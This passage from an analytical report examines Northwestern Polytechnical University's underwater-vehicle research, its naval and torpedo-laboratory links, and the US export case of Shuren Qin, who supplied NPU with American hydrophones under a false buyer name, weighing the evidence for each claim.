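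The record is good evidence that the team can get more than a hundred cheap AUVs working at the same time and keep them together for half an hour. It is weaker evidence of precise coordination, because the Guinness category is for the most AUVs travelling simultaneously, and neither 马 nor 冯 gives the spacing between vehicles or the number of collisions. It's also unclear whether more than 116 vehicles started.

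马 nevertheless calls the result a breakthrough in *shizhan* (实战), a word that usually means actual combat but can also mean practical use. The test took place in a swimming pool, where conditions are very different from either. Currents of half a metre a second, twice the formation's speed, are common near coasts. In a muddy harbour, the vehicles would have to travel almost nose to tail to see one another. The test also didn't include a long journey or an opponent trying to break up the group. Olivier (2026), in *116 drones sous-marins chinois dans le grand bain, c'est un record*, similarly asks how the vehicles would cope at sea.

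NPU shares credit for the TH-618 with Tianhe Haifang, the Xi'an company that developed and makes it. Lei Juan, the company's deputy general manager, said that it was commercialising technology from Chen Jianfeng's team at the School. The team has worked on underwater sensing and target detection for more than 20 years. It is unclear from this how much of the vehicle is NPU's work.

Tianhe Haifang is a subsidiary of Xi'an Tianhe Defense Technology (天和防务), a listed company that also sells command systems for portable air-defence missiles. In its *2024 年年度报告全文* (2025), the parent company describes its UUVs as mainly for detecting military targets, marine science and marine engineering, and claims broad cooperation with the army, navy, air force and rocket force. Its sales of marine products rose from 9.3 million yuan in 2023 to 47.4 million in 2024, about 12% of its revenue. The manufacturer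 clearly has military customers, but none of this shows that the navy has bought the TH-618.

### Other Chinese developers

NPU is one of several strong Chinese developers, and others have built vehicles that dive much deeper. The Shenyang Institute of Automation, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, makes the Haiyi gliders. Digital Trends reported that one had dived to nearly 21,000 feet and that China had released 12 in the South China Sea. The institute also built Haidou-1 with Harbin Engineering University and an optics institute in Xi'an. Janes (2020) reported that it reached 10,907 metres in the Mariana Trench in May 2020. Harbin Engineering University has also led development of its own full-depth AUV, which it describes in *Institute of Marine Vehicle Technology* (2023).

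| Developer | Vehicle | Reported depth |
|---|---|---|
| NPU | Manta ray vehicle, 2021 | 1,025 m |
| NPU | Manta ray vehicle, 2026 | 2,000 m (design limit) |
| Westlake University | Sea Guru-I | 2,036 m |
| Shenyang Institute of Automation | Haiyi glider | nearly 6,400 m |
| Harbin Engineering University | Full-depth AUV | 10,896 m |
| Shenyang Institute of Automation and partners | Haidou-1 | 10,907 m |

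A vehicle for watching reefs doesn't need to reach the bottom of the Mariana Trench, but NPU has no obvious lead in endurance either. Yan and colleagues credit the Haiyi gliders and Tianjin University's Haiyan gliders with repeatedly setting records for both depth and endurance. Among propeller-driven AUVs, the Shenyang institute's Qianlong III covered nearly 100 miles in 42 hours in the South China Sea, according to Popular Science's *These are China's new underwater drones*. It averaged about one metre a second, and the trip was a much harder test than half an hour in a pool. NPU's manta ray vehicles stand out mainly for combining a glider's range with the ability to hover and turn on the spot.

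Harbin Engineering University also discloses more about its funding. Its marine vehicle team reports nearly 100 government projects since about 2016, worth some 380 million yuan. The funders include the equipment and science departments of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces.

The largest Chinese UUVs shown in public are the HSU100 and AJX002, which appeared at Beijing's military parade in September 2025. Yan and colleagues describe both as extra-large vehicles but don't name their makers. They say the research institutes of the China State Shipbuilding Corporation lead China's UUV development, with universities in support, and they credit NPU with important work on the hydrodynamics of unusually shaped UUVs. That expertise would be useful for a large UUV, and NPU may have contributed to one, but no public source seems to link it to either parade vehicle.

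The same review lists five universities' work on robotic fish and other animal-like vehicles, but not NPU's. Its authors work for a competitor, so the omission may not mean much. They think Chinese projects of this kind copy the appearance of animals well but don't yet control their movements like animals. Cao Yong had said in 2019 that there was "almost no difference" between the way his prototype moved and the way a real manta ray does.

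Most of what is known about these vehicles comes from their developers, often through state media. China Daily quoted only two people about the 2026 manta ray vehicle, both from the School. NPU's *Manta ray submersible capable of reaching 2,000-meter depths* (2026) is a repost of the same article, so it adds no independent support. Failures are also less likely to be made public. Westlake University admitted that Sea Guru-I needed five attempts to reach the sea floor. NPU mentions no failed dives in its accounts, though a project this long must have had some. Without tracks, noise measurements or a count of lost vehicles, outsiders can't judge how reliably the manta ray vehicles complete a 60-day glide. Independent witnesses observed the pool record, but that was a much easier task.

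## Naval links in court, export-control and open-source records

Unlike most reports about NPU's vehicles, American court and export-control records don't depend on the university's own account of its work. They have a different bias, because prosecutors and export officials wrote most of them to justify action against NPU or its suppliers. The most detailed records concern Shuren Qin, a businessman who supplied NPU with American hydrophones in 2015 and 2016 by naming another university as the buyer.

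### What the Entity List requires

NPU has been on the Entity List since 14 May 2001. At first, exporters needed a licence to send it any American goods except those classified as EAR99, which are mostly ordinary commercial products such as office chairs. The Commerce Department removed that exception in September 2016. The requirement now covers everything under the department's export rules, which includes almost anything made wholly or partly in the United States, wherever it is.

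Jon Bentsen, who investigated Qin for the Department of Homeland Security, says in *Affidavit of Special Agent Jon Bentsen* (2018) that NPU's Entity List entry was changed in 2016 because the university posed a growing security risk. *Revisions to the Entity List* (2016), the rule that made the change, gives a more technical reason. Another rule published that day moved some encryption products into EAR99. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the list for the Commerce Department, wanted to keep those products from twelve Chinese organisations, including NPU, but did not accuse NPU of anything new.

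The licence requirement for exports to NPU is close to a ban, though not formally one. Exporters generally can't use the exemptions that apply to other buyers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List*, officials must refuse an application if the policy on either the product or the buyer calls for refusal. Bentsen swore in June 2018 that the US government had never granted a licence for exports to NPU.

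NPU's export-control listing is weak evidence about its marine work. The entry refers licence applications to a section of the rules on rockets and uncrewed aircraft, so NPU was probably listed for its aerospace research.

The entry, as revised in 2016, gives three other versions of NPU's name and five addresses, all in Xi'an. At least three seem to be on Youyi West Road, which appears once in translation as "West Friendship Rd." The entry names neither Taicang nor Ningbo. The rules presumably treat a campus as part of the university, but they may not treat a separately registered institute that way. Kharon's *Chinese Aerospace Institute Added to U.S. Export Control List* reports that the Commerce Department separately listed the Ningbo Institute of Technology, a joint venture between Beihang University and the city of Ningbo, although Beihang was already under US export controls.

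### How the hydrophones reached NPU

Qin founded LinkOcean Technologies in the Chinese port of Qingdao in 2005 to import marine instruments. In 2014 he moved to the United States on an investor's visa. Bentsen's affidavit, which draws heavily on emails from Qin's computer, gives the fullest account of the sales to NPU.

In the summer of 2015 a contact at NPU asked LinkOcean for hydrophone prices. A manufacturer in Mississippi quoted $69,000 for 40 of them with cables and attachments. On 20 August a LinkOcean employee told the manufacturer that the user was "Prof. Yang at NWPU". The manufacturer replied the same day that NPU was on the Entity List, so the sale would need a licence.

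Two days later the contact at NPU phoned LinkOcean and told its staff not to mention NPU in overseas orders. An employee emailed this to Qin, with the contact's explanation that NPU "is partly a military unit". The contact suggested naming Shaanxi Normal University instead. Qin eventually told the manufacturer that the buyer was Xi'an Shiyou University, and blamed the earlier name on a new salesperson. A second NPU contact supplied a false end-user certificate. On 2 September the manufacturer told Qin that it no longer needed a licence because the user had changed, but it asked for a letter of assurance. A week later the second contact sent Qin a letter on Xi'an Shiyou's letterhead promising that the hydrophones would have no military use, and Qin passed it on.

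In December 2015 the supplier shipped the 40 hydrophones to Xian Overland, not knowing that NPU owned the company. It sent LinkOcean another 18 in March 2016 and 20 more in December 2016, for a total of 78.

Exporters don't normally need a licence to send this model of hydrophone to China, and a genuine order from Xi'an Shiyou University would have been legal. The case is therefore poor evidence that NPU obtained technology that the United States was keeping from China as a whole, but much better evidence that people at NPU knew about the restrictions and were willing to lie to get around them. The remark about a "military unit" is second-hand and translated from Chinese, but the employee who reported it had no obvious reason to invent it.

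### The prosecution and the defence

The investigation began after Riptide Autonomous Solutions, an American manufacturer, reported in April 2017 that Qin had asked about buying a small UUV for Chinese customers. Undercover agents then discussed AUVs and sonobuoys with him. Sonobuoys are floating devices that listen for submarines and transmit what they detect. *United States v. Shuren Qin* (Casper, 2020), the trial judge's ruling on the evidence, describes these conversations. Qin asked one agent not to tell Xylem, another manufacturer, that the user was in China. He later said that Xylem had quoted him a higher price in China and he didn't want it to know he was getting a better one elsewhere.

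In November 2017 officers questioned Qin at Boston's airport and seized his laptop and phone. The emails about NPU turned up near the end of a 60-day search. When agents arrested him in June 2018, prosecutors alleged that he had exported about 78 hydrophones (Justice Department, *Chinese National Arrested for Conspiring to Illegally Export U.S. Origin Goods*, 2018).

Qin pleaded guilty in April 2021 to ten counts: one each of conspiracy and visa fraud, two each of false statements and smuggling, and four of money laundering. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Illegal Exports to Northwestern Polytechnical University* gives the number of hydrophones as "at least 60" and doesn't explain the drop from 78. The first and third shipments total 60, so prosecutors may have left out the 18 sent in March 2016. That would also fit the two smuggling counts.

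In September 2021 Casper sentenced Qin to two years in prison, followed by two years of supervision, and fined him $20,000. Prosecutors had sought seven and a half years in prison. Qin also faced deportation proceedings after his release, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced for Illegal Exports to Northwestern Polytechnical University*.

The defence argued that Qin, a marine biologist, had set up LinkOcean to supply scientists, and that the hydrophones had civilian scientific uses. His lawyers said he did not know why NPU wanted them. "These are not top-secret technologies," Sara Silva, one of the lawyers, told reporters. Her description is consistent with the hydrophones' export classification. Qin could also have known that NPU was a restricted buyer without knowing its plans. The Taipei Times, which reported these arguments, quoted nobody from NPU or the Chinese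 government.

An appeals court upheld Qin's convictions in January 2023. The court's opinion, *United States v. Shuren Qin* (Barron, 2023), is about whether the search of his devices was lawful and does not determine what NPU did with the hydrophones. Because Qin had pleaded guilty, no jury examined that question either.

The first order was for 40 identical hydrophones, which were more likely to be for arrays than for single recordings. An array of 40 could improve the signal-to-noise ratio up to 40-fold. Engineers could use such an array to listen for submarines, study whales or test a new beamforming method in a lake. The Justice Department called the hydrophones "key anti-submarine warfare products", which fairly describes one possible use. None of the court records identifies the project that received them.

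### Goods that went to other customers

Some commentary on the case credits NPU with far more than hydrophones. Defense One's *How China Steals US Tech to Catch Up in Underwater Warfare*, a 2021 article by the analysts Ma Xiu and P. W. Singer, begins by saying that LinkOcean sent a university some $100,000 worth of equipment, including sonobuoys, side-scan sonars and an AUV. Side-scan sonar maps the sea floor on both sides of its path. The court records give a different picture:

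| Goods | Customer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrophones | NPU | 78 alleged, at least 60 admitted |
| Side-scan sonar system | A PLA unit | Exported in November 2015 |
| UUVs, uncrewed surface vessels and robotic boats | Not named | Exported |
| AUVs from Riptide, OceanServer and Xylem | A scientist, according to Qin | No sale |
| Sonobuoys | Not named | Qin asked for quotes, but says he decided not to buy |

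The $100,000 was for the hydrophones alone. *China's Underwater Ambitions Built on U.S. Technology* (Kim and Rubenfeld, 2021), an investigation for the research company Kharon, cites an indictment that put LinkOcean's sales to state-controlled bodies at about $8 million between 2015 and 2018. NPU's known purchases come to little more than 1% of that. Court records also describe the navy's submarine academy as a "VIP" customer of LinkOcean. Qin clearly sold to the navy, but a shared supplier is weak evidence that NPU and the navy were working together.

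### The torpedo-guidance laboratory

Ma and Singer's claims about the School's most important laboratory are better supported. They argue that the Underwater Information and Control Laboratory is also the Key Laboratory of Torpedo Guidance Technology, and say that NPU runs it jointly with the 705 Institute, the torpedo research institute of the China State Shipbuilding Corporation. According to Ma and Singer, the institute's research underpins every torpedo in Chinese naval service, including the Yu-6, which some believe is based on the American Mark 48.

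The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, had already suggested that the two laboratories might be the same. Ma and Singer agree because the laboratories' missions, staff and partner organisations overlap almost completely. Their conclusion is an inference, since they quote no document showing that both names refer to one laboratory, and two separate but closely related laboratories could share all three.

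In *Modeling Method of Torpedo Testability Based on Multi-Signal Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2017) built a computer model of a whole torpedo to work out how easily engineers could detect and locate faults in it. Four of them gave the 705 Institute as their address and two gave the Underwater Information and Control Laboratory. Both addresses have the postcode 710077, whereas the School's postcode is 710072. The laboratory therefore seems to have premises in or near the 705 Institute, and at least some of its staff work on torpedoes. This makes joint management more likely. However, the paper uses only the laboratory's official name, so it doesn't confirm the torpedo-guidance name.

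Chinese defence laboratories often have two names, and the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI) has compiled a database of them. A defence laboratory for ballistics in Nanjing, for example, is called the National Key Laboratory of Transient Physics in English. Similarly, the Chinese name of NPU's aerodynamics laboratory includes "national defence science and technology" (国防科技), but the university's *State Key Labs* calls it the "National Key Laboratory of Aerodynamic Design and Research". The CASI database also links a laboratory for solid rocket engines to both NPU and an institute of the state space corporation. A torpedo laboratory with a neutral public name and an industrial partner would fit this pattern.

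The 705 Institute therefore probably co-manages the laboratory, while the second name is plausible but unproven. The joint management matters more because it would give China's main torpedo developer a direct say in the School's most important laboratory and an easy way to use its results. But the laboratory also works on general problems of underwater sensing and navigation, and no public record shows which of its results, if any, have been used in a torpedo.

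The laboratory has also published a list of its equipment, with brands and countries of origin. Ma and Singer found servers, measuring instruments and acoustic modems on it. The American suppliers included Sun Microsystems, Agilent and Tektronix. The list also included an Iver2 AUV from OceanServer, a model that the US military uses for underwater research. OceanServer had refused to sell vehicles to Qin, so the laboratory presumably got this one some other way.

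It is unclear when the vehicle arrived or who bought it. If Bentsen was right that NPU never received a licensed export, any direct sale that needed a licence was illegal. A dealer outside the United States may have supplied the vehicle, or the 705 Institute may have bought it. One survey vehicle would have been useful mainly as a test platform and an example of American design, and would not have given the laboratory a ready-made weapon.

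Ma and Singer also say that NPU's Underwater Information and Control Laboratory and the smaller acoustic testing laboratory manage an Unmanned Navigation Technology Research Center in Ningbo, which studies propulsion, navigation and acoustics for UUVs. If so, some of the School's vehicle research has moved to the coast, under the same laboratory that appears to be tied to the torpedo industry.

### Graduates, risk ratings and naval co-authors

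More than 40% of employed NPU graduates from 2017 or 2018 were working in the defence system, according to a 2019 ASPI report cited by Radio Free Asia. This suggests that training people is one of NPU's main contributions to the armed forces. But the figure leaves out graduates who went on to further study, and it covers the whole university, including its large aerospace schools, so the share for the School could be higher or lower. "Defence system" is also a broad term that may include engineers at state shipbuilders who work on civilian vessels such as ferries.

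ASPI also rated NPU "very high risk" in its China Defence Universities Tracker, a database that the US State Department helped to fund. ASPI's *Major Expansion* explains that the four risk levels, from low to very high, reflect how close an institution is to China's military and security services. The rating is meant to help foreign universities decide whom to work with. It is a judgement about the whole institution, based on public information, and adds little evidence about any particular laboratory.

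ASPI expanded the tracker in 2025 to more than 180 institutions and revised its ratings. The Strategist's *ASPI’s China Defence Universities Tracker* says the revisions reflect closer ties between dozens of leading universities and state arms manufacturers. Only subscribers can see most of the new ratings, including NPU's. ASPI still publicly rates Harbin Institute of Technology, another of the Seven Sons, as very high risk, so NPU's rating has probably not fallen.

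Co-authored papers are more specific evidence of naval links. The 2012 gliding torpedo paper by Wang and colleagues had four authors, one of whom worked at the state shipbuilder's 710 Institute in Yichang, so the study was not purely academic. In December 2020, researchers from NPU and the PLA Naval Research Academy published an article about UUVs. According to Kim and Rubenfeld, it proposed using underwater gliders and similar vehicles to help protect China's maritime rights, including in contested areas such as the South China Sea.

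That article is the clearest public sign that NPU researchers have worked directly with the navy on how to use UUVs. "Protecting maritime rights" can cover anything from mapping the sea floor to following foreign submarines. The article was a proposal and, like the School's anti-submarine simulation and Cao Yong's hopes for armed manta ray vehicles, is evidence of what NPU researchers want to make possible, but it doesn't show that the navy has put any of their vehicles into service.
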